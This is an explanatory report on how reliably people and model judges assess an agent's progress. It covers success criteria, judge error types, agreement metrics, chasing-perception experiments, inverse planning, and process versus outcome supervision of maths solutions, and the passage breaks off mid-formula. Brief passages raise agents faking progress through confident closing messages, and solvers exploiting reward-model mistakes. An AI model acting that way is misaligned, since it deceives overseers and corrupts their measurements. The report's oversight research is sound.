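# How reliably humans and models judge an agent's progress when success is defined and when it must be inferred

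## What it means to judge an agent's progress

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as a robot moving through a building or a language model that opens web pages and runs commands. Judging an agent's progress means deciding whether it has done what its user wanted or is on course to do it. Developers use these judgements to report success rates and to choose runs for further training, and overseers use them to decide when to step in while an agent is working. People make some of these judgements, and language models make many of the rest. Their accuracy depends partly on whether they know what counts as success or have to infer it.

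If a household robot is sent to a marked door, an observer can judge whether it got there mainly by measuring its distance from the door. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends counting a run as a success only if the robot signals that it is done while within a fixed distance of the goal, by default twice the width of its body. The distance is measured along the shortest path through the building, so a robot can be just behind a wall from the door and still be too far away. A robot that passes the door and keeps going without signalling has failed.

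The instruction "Tidy the bedroom" doesn't define success, so the observer has to infer a rule from the state of the room, general habits and what is known of the owner's taste, which varies from person to person. *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) models where individual users want the same object to go. For one of its two sample users, a mug belonged in the kitchen, on the counter or in the sink. *Housekeep* (2022), a simulated benchmark, gives the agent no explicit instructions about what to move and defines a clean house using a collection of human placement preferences.

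A task's *success criterion* is the condition that decides whether it has been done. The door has an *explicit criterion*, which the judge receives in a form that can be checked. The bedroom has an *inferred criterion*, which the judge must work out from the request, the agent's behaviour or other signals. The same task can have either kind. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household activities, gives each activity a goal condition, a logical expression that must be true for the activity to count as a success. Its *Task 18* defines "tidying bedroom" as moving the book from the bed onto either nightstand and placing two sandals side by side next to the bed. Its *tidying bedroom 0* states the same task in machine-readable form, with a starting state (sandals on the floor, book on the bed) and a list of relations that must hold at the end. Whoever wrote this definition inferred the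 criterion in advance for every later judge, so if the owner wanted the sandals in the wardrobe, all of those judges will be wrong in the same way.

A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether the agent has succeeded or made progress. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest model judge as a function that takes the thing under evaluation and any accompanying context, and returns a verdict. For an agent, the thing under evaluation is usually a *trajectory*, the full record of its observations, actions and messages on one task. Trajectories contain many *proxies*, signals that usually go with success but are not success itself. For example, a robot that keeps picking things up looks as if it is tidying. A closing message that the room is now in order is also a proxy, and it is easy to produce.

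### Finished, helpful, still possible

Studies of "progress" often mix up whether the agent has finished, whether a given step helped, and whether the task can still be done. A robot that lifts the book off the bed has helped without finishing. If it then drops a sandal down a stairwell it cannot descend, it can no longer finish the task, but lifting the book still counts as a helpful step.

Even judging whether an agent finished its task requires choosing when to check. *NavVerse* (2026), a navigation benchmark, reports success based on the agent's final position and, separately, "oracle success", which counts an agent that came close enough to the goal at any time. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), which tests robot manipulation, excludes from its count of final goals any that the robot met and later undid.

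A score that gives partial credit can be much higher than the success rate. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completed. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in the 2026 challenge. On the official test, it had a Q-score of 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its tasks. The gap can be much wider on a single task. In one of the team's own rounds of ten runs, "tidying living room" had an average Q-score of 0.525, but no run completed the task.

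Judging whether a step helped is harder than judging whether the task is done. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each step taken by agents operating desktop computers. The labels recorded which subgoal the step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. They suspect that feasibility and progress are the more subjective labels. A subgoal may seem infeasible because the menu option it needs is hidden in a sub-menu. An edit to a program may add the feature the user asked for but break something else, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that is progress. Independent annotators agreed less on these two labels, with a kappa (explained below) of 0.85 for feasibility and 0.87 for progress, compared with 0.94 for completion.

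The question "Can it still be done?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean done by anyone or done by this agent. *AgentPRM* (2025) takes the second meaning. It uses value functions from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the expected chance of eventual success from the state $s_t$, and $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is that chance once the agent has taken action $a_t$. A step helped if $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is larger than $V^{\pi}(s_t)$. Both quantities depend on $\pi$, so a state from which a weak agent is very unlikely to succeed may be easy for a strong one. Two judges can therefore disagree about a state even if both have read the trajectory correctly.

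The distinction between result and step also applies to training. *Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final result only, while *process supervision* is feedback on each intermediate step, such as a label on every line of a mathematical solution. Developers train a *reward model* to predict a judge's verdicts, then use it to score another model's output. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which assign one reward to the whole trajectory, from process reward models, which assign one to each step. A *rubric* is a written list of separate criteria that a judge can check. Wang and colleagues distinguish rubric items, which an agent can typically satisfy independently, from the subgoals of a long computer task, which it often has to complete in order.

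### Four places where a verdict can go wrong

A verdict can be wrong because the criterion is wrong, the facts are wrong, or the judge misapplies the criterion to the facts. To compare the cases in later sections, this report divides these errors further into four kinds. The division is a working tool, not an established taxonomy, and some verdicts involve more than one kind of error.

A *specification error* occurs when the stated criterion differs from what was wanted. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 6,500 simulated runs of a kitchen robot that people had labelled as successes or failures. The simulator's built-in checks agreed with the human labels on only 69.09% of runs. For "place the mug under the coffee dispenser", the check tested whether the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper was out of the way, so a mug lying on its side passed. Across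 all tasks, the checks passed 22% of the failures and failed 37% of the successes.

An *inference error* occurs when the judge guesses the wrong criterion. Lyu and colleagues had a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, write its own success conditions from the instruction alone. It sometimes added requirements that nobody had set, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start. Agreement was 82.52%. When the model also saw the scene before the robot acted and a picture of the target object, the share of successes it wrongly marked as failures dropped from 17.81% to 7.81%.

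The judge that guessed did better than the check with an explicit criterion, by 13 points, because the explicit criterion was incomplete. A good explicit criterion did better than both. When the model also used a generated picture of the goal to refine its written conditions before looking at the outcome, agreement rose to 96.83%. The same procedure raised agreement for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, from 86.12% to 96.88%.

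The 206 remaining mistakes were mostly *evidence errors*, where the judge cannot see, or does not look at, the facts that settle the question. They clustered on actions such as starting a kettle or closing a refrigerator door, where the final camera frames show the decisive state poorly. You et al. describe the same problem for software agents. The files, database records and live web pages that settle the question may lie outside the written record, and a judge that can only read the record cannot check them.

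An *application error* occurs when the judge has the right criterion and the evidence but applies the criterion wrongly. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compares the judgements of a model that sees the full trace of actions with those of human annotators on each criterion. The model made no errors on observable actions such as taps and swipes, but it erred 13 to 16% of the time on semantic criteria, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. Some of those cases may instead be evidence errors, since a judge cannot check a summary against a text that the trace does not fully show.

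An explicit criterion rules out inference error by definition. It offers no protection against the other three.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, called the *ground truth*. For example, in a set of 100 runs where 30 really succeed, a judge might pass 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
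|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Run failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 83%. The other measures treat a success as the "positive" case, as *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) does. *Precision* is the share of runs the judge passed that actually succeeded, here 27 of 41, or 66%. *Recall* is the share of actual successes that the judge passed, here 90%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.76, and it is low whenever either is low.

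The 14 failures that the judge passed are *false passes*. Because of them, a developer who trusts this judge will report a success rate of 41% when the true rate is 30%. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that false passes matter more than false fails, because a false pass lets a broken agent through and a false fail leads to a retry. Accuracy does not distinguish the two. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a model that classifies the state of a robot's task as success, failure or in progress. Its average accuracy was 93.3%, and all its errors were false successes. It classified 6.7% of the failed states and 13.3% of the unfinished ones as successes.

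False passes distort a success rate more when the agent succeeds less often. If only 10 of the 100 runs succeed, the same judge passes 9 successes and 18 failures, so it reports a 27% success rate and two-thirds of its passes are wrong. With 70 real successes it reports 69%, which is almost correct because the successes it wrongly rejects nearly offset the failures it wrongly passes. A judge's precision on one mix of runs therefore may not hold on another. *CUA-Universe* (2026) addresses this by sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs for human review, then reweighting the results to match the true mix.

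A developer who knows the judge's error rates can also undo the distortion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes $\theta$ for the true success rate, $q_1$ for the share of successes that the judge passes, $q_0$ for the share of failures that it fails and $p$ for the success rate that it reports. Then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

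In the example, $\theta = (0.41+0.80-1)/(0.80+0.90-1) = 0.30$. Nobody knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a smaller set of runs with known labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly for a weak judge, because the denominator is close to zero. If a judge passes 55% of successes and 45% of failures, an error of one percentage point in $p$ moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

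A judge can also achieve high accuracy by always giving the more common verdict. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side's verdict is "pass". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the judge in the table, $p_e$ is 0.536 and kappa is 0.63. This counts as "substantial" agreement on a common verbal scale, even though the judge inflates the success rate by more than a third.

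*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to judges that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing. Quinn and colleagues report a test on 62 runs, of which 10 succeeded. A rule that marked every run as a failure had higher accuracy than their best model judge (83.9% against 77.4%) but a lower kappa (0 against 0.09). The model judge's AUROC was 0.485, slightly below guessing.

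### Where the ground truth comes from

All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct, but the labels usually come from a person's verdict or an automatic test, and either can be wrong. A program can pass its tests and still have problems that would lead a maintainer to reject it. *AJ-Bench* (2026) takes some of its computer-use trajectories from an older benchmark that labels them with scripts, and it inspects each of those trajectories by hand because the scripts cannot cover every edge case. Scripts can also be too strict. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, rule-based checks counted far fewer successes than the experts did.

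Expert labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 trajectories that *AgentRewardBench* annotators had marked as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of these, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

Some disagreements between a judge and the labels come from different definitions of success rather than from mistakes. In *OSReward* (2026), annotators fail any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through its environment, even if the answer is correct. A judge that passes a lucky guess is therefore wrong by those labels, but it would be right if the labels required only a correct answer.

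Noisy labels limit what a reported accuracy can show. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a judge independently errs on 5% of runs, the judge will match the labels on only 90.5% of runs and appear less accurate than it is. Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of this limit. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports pairwise agreement of 88.4% before the annotators discussed their differences. Agreement was 95.4% for the robot runs of Lyu and colleagues, whose best judge matched the labels on 96.88%, but that figure does not show that the judge is more reliable than a person. The judge and annotators may also make the same mistakes. If an agent's confident closing message convinces both that a failed run succeeded, the judge's error counts as a correct verdict and raises its measured accuracy.

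## Seeing which disc is chasing another

Labels are hardest to dispute when the person who supplies them also programmed the agent. Psychologists who study how people perceive goals can do this with films of simple moving shapes. In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl showed viewers several identical-looking discs. In some films every disc moved at random. In others one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". Viewers had to decide whether there was a wolf and which disc it was, and the program that moved the discs determined the right answer. The wolf succeeds if it catches the sheep. Viewers know in general what a chase is, but they have to work out from the movement which disc is the target.

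### How straight a chase has to be

Gao, Newman and Scholl varied the *chasing subtlety*, which is the largest angle by which the wolf may stray from the direct path to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, while at 30° it may head up to 30° to either side. Viewers became less accurate as this angle increased.

That experiment and the later ones on subtlety were small, with 12 to 22 participants each. Kon, Khemlani and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictions and Implications for Chasing Subtlety*, ran two larger ones, with 97 and 87 viewers after exclusions. Their task was easier in one respect, because only the red circle could be the chaser. One or five other circles moved around it. Viewers first pressed a key to report whether there was a chase, then clicked on the circle being chased. In half of the films, the red circle pursued an invisible target. It moved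 in the same way as a real chaser, so viewers could not succeed just by noticing that it moved with purpose.

Viewers almost always detected chases at 0° and 30° but missed more at 60°. They were also worse at naming the target at 60° when there were five circles to choose from. In the first experiment, correct answers took about 1.2 seconds longer at 60° than at 0°.

A wolf that strays by up to 60° still approaches a distant, stationary target at about 83% of the speed of a direct pursuer, if it is equally likely to take any angle in that range. With a limit of 30°, it approaches at about 95% of that speed. Viewers therefore began to miss chases in which the wolf was still making good progress.

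Feedback that gradually revealed what the experimenters counted as chasing seems to have made little difference to viewers' accuracy, presumably because viewers already shared that criterion. Kon and colleagues raised the possibility that viewers who report no chase at 60° have seen the film correctly but don't consider it a chase. In their first experiment, they told viewers after each film whether they had been right, and in the second they didn't. If viewers had been using a different criterion, accuracy at 60° should have been much lower without feedback, but the results were similar. Overall accuracy was 82% in the first experiment and 81% in the second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the first group were online workers with a mean age of 42 and the second were students with a mean age of about 20.

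Many people misjudged certain films. In one, the red circle sometimes moved towards a green circle during the first half, although it wasn't chasing it. On 34% of viewings, people reported a chase, and all of them named the green circle. In another, the red circle chased an orange one, but a yellow circle briefly followed the orange one near the start. Viewers picked the wrong target 42% of the time, usually the yellow circle. These were the 0° films with the most errors, so their error rates aren't typical.

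Kon and colleagues had predicted both mistakes before collecting any data, using a computer model of how people direct their attention. The model tracks the red circle, extends its path forward and moves a small window along that line. Whenever another circle falls inside the window, the model adds one to that circle's count, and it reports a chase once a count reaches a threshold. A few coincidental alignments can therefore make it report a chase that isn't there. It always made this error on a third film, but only 18% of people did. Most people seem to have watched long enough to see the red circle change course.

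### Finding the wolf when the sheep is known

Viewers have less to infer when they know which disc is being chased. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, Ji, Ward and Green (2023) coloured the chased disc (the sheep) green in most of their films and asked viewers to find the chaser (the wolf) among white discs of identical size and speed. Viewers answered at the end of the film and always had to pick a disc.

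| Experiment | Viewers | Green disc | Disc to find | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wolf steered by a program | 81 | Sheep | Wolf | 46% | 5% |
| 1, wolf steered by a person | 81 | Sheep | Wolf | 27% | 5% |
| 2, three pursuit strategies | 42 | Sheep | Wolf | Well above chance | 5% or 9% |
| 3, wolf task | 40 | Sheep | Wolf | 57% | 5% or 9% |
| 3, sheep task | 40 | Wolf | Sheep | 72% | 5% or 9% |
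| 4, sheep invisible | 45 | None | Wolf | At or below chance | 5% or 9% |

The films in Experiment 1 lasted 5 to 15 seconds and showed 20 numbered white discs, one of which was the wolf, chasing the sheep. A person steered the sheep. In some films a program steered the wolf straight at it, and in others a second person steered the wolf. Viewers did far better than chance at picking out both kinds of wolf, but even with the easier kind they were wrong more than half the time, although they knew which disc was the sheep and that one of the others was chasing it.

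Human wolves may have been harder to find because they did not always head straight for the sheep. Experiment 2 therefore compared three programmed strategies that resembled those Ji and colleagues had seen people use. A direct wolf always moved towards the sheep. An intercepting wolf moved towards a predicted meeting point. A mimicking wolf copied the sheep's movements (if the sheep went left, so did the wolf) until the two were close, then went straight for it. The sheep now circled the edge of the screen. Viewers found the direct wolf most often and the mimicking wolf least often.

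The strategies' success rates ran in the opposite order. In simulations, the direct wolf caught the sheep 37.6% of the time, the intercepting wolf 84.93% and the mimicking wolf 99.35%. The sheep was faster than the wolf, so a wolf that aimed at the sheep's current position often missed. Viewers weren't wrong about the wolves' chances, because they were asked only which disc was chasing. But an overseer who used directness to estimate progress would have ranked the three strategies in reverse order of success.

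Experiment 2 also tested whether viewers simply looked for the disc whose movements were most closely related to the sheep's. Each film included a decoy that chased the sheep's mirror image instead of the sheep, so its movements were as closely related to the sheep's as the wolf's were. When viewers picked a wrong disc, they chose the decoy only 0.55% of the time, far less often than chance. The decoy was usually far from the sheep, which probably helped viewers avoid choosing it.

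Viewers found the wolf less often among 19 ordinary distractors than among 10, which suggests that they had to search for it. Meyerhoff, Huff and Schwan (2013), in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, reached the same conclusion by measuring how much each added object slowed people down. The delay was twice as long when people looked for a chase as when they looked for objects of the same colour. A viewer who can inspect only a few discs at a time can miss a chase even if the evidence is on the screen throughout.

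In Experiment 3, the same people looked for the wolf in some films and for the sheep in others. They did better with the sheep, although Ji and colleagues had thought the wolf might be easier to find because a chaser is usually more important to notice. One likely reason is that the sheep kept circling the screen, so viewers may have found it by that movement without judging whether anything was chasing it.

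In Experiment 4, the sheep was invisible. The wolf moved exactly as before, but viewers couldn't find it. With 19 distractors they did no better than chance, and with 10 they did slightly worse. They knew what a wolf was and what it was trying to do, so this was an evidence error. They were hardly to blame, because the distractors were also pursuing invisible targets and little on the screen set the wolf apart.

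The accuracies in the table are comparable only within an experiment, and even then the two tasks in Experiment 3 used different speeds. The 46% in Experiment 1 comes from people watching on their own computers, with a human-steered sheep and distractors that moved at random. The 57% in Experiment 3 comes from a laboratory, with a circling sheep, purposeful distractors and fewer discs in half the films. None of the experiments showed the same films once with a green sheep and once with a white one, so they don't measure how much knowing the target helps. They also don't measure the rate of false passes, because every film contained a wolf.

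### Shapes that only seem to be chasing

A real predator usually faces its prey, which gives viewers another signal of a chase. To separate facing from chasing, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl showed people pointed shapes that moved at random but always faced one disc (*The wolfpack effect*, 2010). The shapes seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack. This illusion made people worse at detecting a real chase, and when they steered a disc themselves, they avoided shapes that pointed at it.

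Viewers used facing as a proxy for pursuit, but in the films, the direction a shape faced didn't show whether it was chasing. They had the right criterion and could see the shapes' positions change, so this was probably an application error. Relying on facing led them to judge wrongly that the pack was chasing, and it also drew them away from the real wolf.

Observers can also make the reverse mistake and overlook a disc that chases only some of the time. In *Chasing vs. Stalking* (2011), Gao and Scholl had participants steer the sheep and try to escape from a wolf that looked like the distractors. The wolf repeatedly broke off its pursuit and wandered at random. Participants were worse at escaping when it spent less of its time chasing. They probably had more trouble telling which disc to avoid, since a wolf that chases less should otherwise be easier to escape.

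Ji and colleagues suggest that viewers treat movements away from the sheep as evidence against a chase, which would also explain why the mimicking wolf was so hard to find. In their pilot work, some people playing the wolf moved to a good spot and waited there for the sheep. A waiting wolf is carrying out a plan, but for several seconds it looks the same as a disc with no goal.

### Working back from movement to goal

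*Inverse planning* is a mathematical account of how an observer could infer a goal from movement. Planning starts from a goal and arrives at actions. Inverse planning assumes that the agent plans sensibly and works back from its actions to its goal, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action}) \propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

Here $P(\text{goal})$ is how likely the goal was before the agent moved, and $P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})$ is how likely the agent would be to move this way if it had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

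For example, suppose a movement has probability 0.5 if the agent is heading for target A and 0.1 if it is heading for any other target. If A and B are the only targets and are equally likely, A's product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so A's probability is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. With ten equally likely targets, A's product is 0.05 and the other nine add up to 0.09, so A's probability is only 36%. The same movement leaves A with a lower probability because there are more alternatives to rule out.

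If the two movements are independent given the goal, a second movement with the same probabilities raises the probability that A is the target, out of ten, to about 74%. With $n$ equally likely targets, A's probability after $k$ such movements is $5^k/(5^k+n-1)$.

| Movements towards A | 2 targets | 10 targets | 36 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 36% | 13% |
| 2 | 96% | 74% | 42% |
| 3 | 99% | 93% | 78% |

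The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to mark the sheep in green. In Experiment 1 of Ji and colleagues, a viewer who knew which disc was the sheep had 20 possible wolves to consider. If all 21 discs had been white, the viewer would have had to consider 420 possible pairs of wolf and sheep. With the probabilities above, the right answer has a probability of 87% after three movements if the sheep is known, but only 23% if it isn't. After two more movements, the probability with an unknown sheep rises to 88%. An ideal observer could therefore make up for not knowing the sheep by watching a little longer. Not knowing would probably be a greater handicap for people who can check only a few discs at a time.

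Inverse planning also shows how an observer can be confidently wrong. The value of $P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})$ depends on how the observer expects an agent with that goal to behave. Someone who expects wolves to go straight for their sheep will think a wolf is unlikely to step away from them. If such a step has probability 0.1 for a wolf and 0.5 for anything else, it cancels the evidence from one step toward the sheep. The mimicking wolf takes many steps away, and each one counts against the true answer, so more footage won't necessarily correct the observer.

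More footage also helps little when two goals require the same movements. In Kon and colleagues' film, while the yellow circle was following the orange one, a red circle heading for either would have moved in much the same way. The observer has to wait until the targets separate to tell which one the red circle is heading for.

### People and models on scenes with 36 possible goals

A chase involves one kind of goal, and the viewer only has to work out which agent has it. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested people and models on a harder problem, using 100 animations of two agents moving among walls, circular objects and four coloured landmarks. One agent might be trying to push the blue circle to the red landmark while the other tries to keep it away. Viewers picked each agent's goal from a list of all 36 possible goals, then labelled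 the relation between the two agents as friendly, neutral or adversarial.

Twenty people judged each animation. On average they correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations, where guessing would have given about 3% and 33%. There were only three relations to choose from, so the higher score for relations doesn't show that people perceive them better than goals. Still, it means a viewer can often tell that two agents are at odds without knowing exactly what either wants.

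Individual mistakes seem to largely cancel out. In a separate experiment by Ying and colleagues on animations of the same kind, the most common answer was right for 97% of goals and 99% of relations. The participants were different, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 doesn't measure exactly how much voting adds. But it suggests that the animations usually contained enough evidence for the right answer, and that individual viewers often failed to use it.

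Ying and colleagues compared people with four models. Their own, SIMPLE, is an inverse planner with a physics engine. It proposes a hypothesis about the agents' goals, relations and strengths, simulates the scene that would follow, and compares the simulation with the film. If $s^t$ is what the film shows at time $t$ and $\hat{s}^t$ is what the simulation predicts, the likelihood of the film under the hypothesis is

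$$e^{-\beta\sum_t \lVert s^t-\hat{s}^t\rVert},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The larger the total mismatch, the less likely the hypothesis. SIMPLE starts with 15 hypotheses and revises them over six rounds, looking especially at stretches of the film where the simulation went wrong.

SIMPLE had the highest overall accuracy of the four models on both goals and relations. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's on relations in any type of scene, or on goals in three of the four types. In the fourth type, where both agents wanted the same object but meant to take it to different places, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals (95% confidence interval 41% to 77%) and people identified 76%. SIMPLE tended to infer that one agent was trying to thwart the other, when each was pursuing its own aim and the two aims happened to conflict.

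A second planner used no physics. It reduced each moment to a list of facts, such as which agent was touching which object, and looked for the goal that best explained how the list changed. It could recognise when two agents were acting independently, but it identified only 35% of their goals in those scenes. Knowing whether an agent is strong enough to push a circle helps in judging whether it is trying to push the circle to a landmark.

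The other two models learned from data and did no explicit planning. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on these animations, got none of the relations right in scenes where agents competed for an object. Two agents pulling one circle in opposite directions move together, and the network often classified this as cooperation. By contrast, people watching the discs had almost never mistaken the decoy that moved in step with the sheep for the chaser.

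The vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a description of the rules and the same list of goals as the human viewers. It also did badly on the competing agents. SIMPLE tended to be unsure about the same films as people were. The correlation between its probabilities and the spread of human answers was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, compared with less than 0.6 for Gemini and the other two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do. SIMPLE's lead does not show that judges in general need a physics engine, because its builders gave it a simulator of the exact world shown in the films.

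### How far this carries over to oversight

Like these viewers, an overseer of a working agent must decide from its behaviour what it is trying to do and whether it is making progress. The experiments show that people can do this quickly and without special training, at least when the goal is familiar. They also show that people rely on directness, proximity and orientation, and that an agent can be effective without any of these cues or display them without pursuing the goal.

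The viewers had several advantages that an overseer may lack. Viewers of Ying and colleagues' animations chose from a complete list of goals, whereas an overseer may never think of the goal an agent has adopted. Except when the sheep was invisible, viewers could see the facts that settled the question. The discs also gained nothing from a viewer's verdict, so none had a reason to hide a chase or fake one.

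The discs also make progress unusually easy to see, because the distance between the wolf and the sheep is always visible. Judging whether a computer agent's step makes progress requires knowing what the software will do next, which the screen may not show. Even with the discs, distance can mislead. The direct wolf looked the most like a chaser but usually failed to catch its sheep, and a viewer who had followed it for ten seconds would have had little reason to expect that.

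## Mathematical solutions judged by the answer or by each step

A judge of a mathematics problem often knows the correct answer, and a program can compare it with the last line of a solution. The known answer is an explicit criterion for the result but only a proxy for sound reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method also turns 12/24 into 1/4, when it equals 1/2.

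Someone who needs only the number can ignore the method, but a teacher, or a developer who wants to train a model on the solution, needs the steps to be read and judged too. The steps are all on the page, so a judge who misses a faulty one has usually made an application error.

### Right answers from faulty steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision by training a language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions, a program kept those with the right answer, and the model learned from them. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete human solutions.

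At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or the one with the most votes after a reward model weighted each solution's vote. For each system, people checked 200 solutions with correct answers for faulty steps.

| Trained on | Answer chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
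| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two systems are nearly equal when judged by their answers, but the outcome-based one more often reached right answers by faulty reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a fault counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if a mark from either rater is enough.

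One of these faulty solutions concerned a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but in an earlier step it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet its judgments of individual steps agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

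How often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning depends on the problem. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts check solutions that twelve open models had written to problems from four public collections. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% from the harder OlympiadBench, and 51.8% from Omni-MATH, the hardest. An answer check used to judge reasoning would therefore have a precision of 96.5% on GSM8K, the easiest collection, and 48.2% on Omni-MATH. It would rarely reject a sound solution, since fewer than 1% of the cases combined sound steps with a wrong answer.

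Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. It tested different models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of experts to check the reasoning, so some of the difference may come from better solutions or from errors that the checker missed.

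### Choosing among many solutions

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between the two kinds of supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They generated many solutions to each MATH problem with a model based on GPT-4, then used a reward model to pick the best one. A pick counted as correct if its final answer was right.

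The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step can therefore give a long solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

On 500 held-out problems, the process reward model picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

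These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment using the large process reward model instead of a human judge. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's judgment of each step, its judgment of the whole solution, and an automatic check of the final answer.

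Step labels worked best at every amount of data, followed by the large model's whole-solution verdicts and then answer checks. The large model's verdicts probably did better than answer checks because of solutions like the pupil's 16/64, which pass the answer check but which the model can mark wrong. Step labels have the further advantage of recording where a solution goes wrong. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information.

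Lightman and colleagues argue that scale explains why their result conflicts with the earlier one. In their experiment, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the gap appeared as process supervision increased. They did not train the solver against the reward model, so they did not test whether the solver would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

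### Two ways to label a step

To train the large model, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The annotators knew the final answer but didn't see a worked solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked any other step negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step.

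In an early phase, the annotators labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress towards the answer. The scoring rule that performed best still counted neutral steps as positive, so it measured correctness more than progress.

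Human labels are expensive. A program can replace them if the final answer is known, by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it gets the answer right. If $x_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step $t$ and $\mu$ is the model that continues it, the program estimates

$$V^{\mu}(x_{1:t}) = P(\text{right answer}\mid x_{1:t},\mu) \quad\text{by}\quad \hat V=\frac{k}{n},$$

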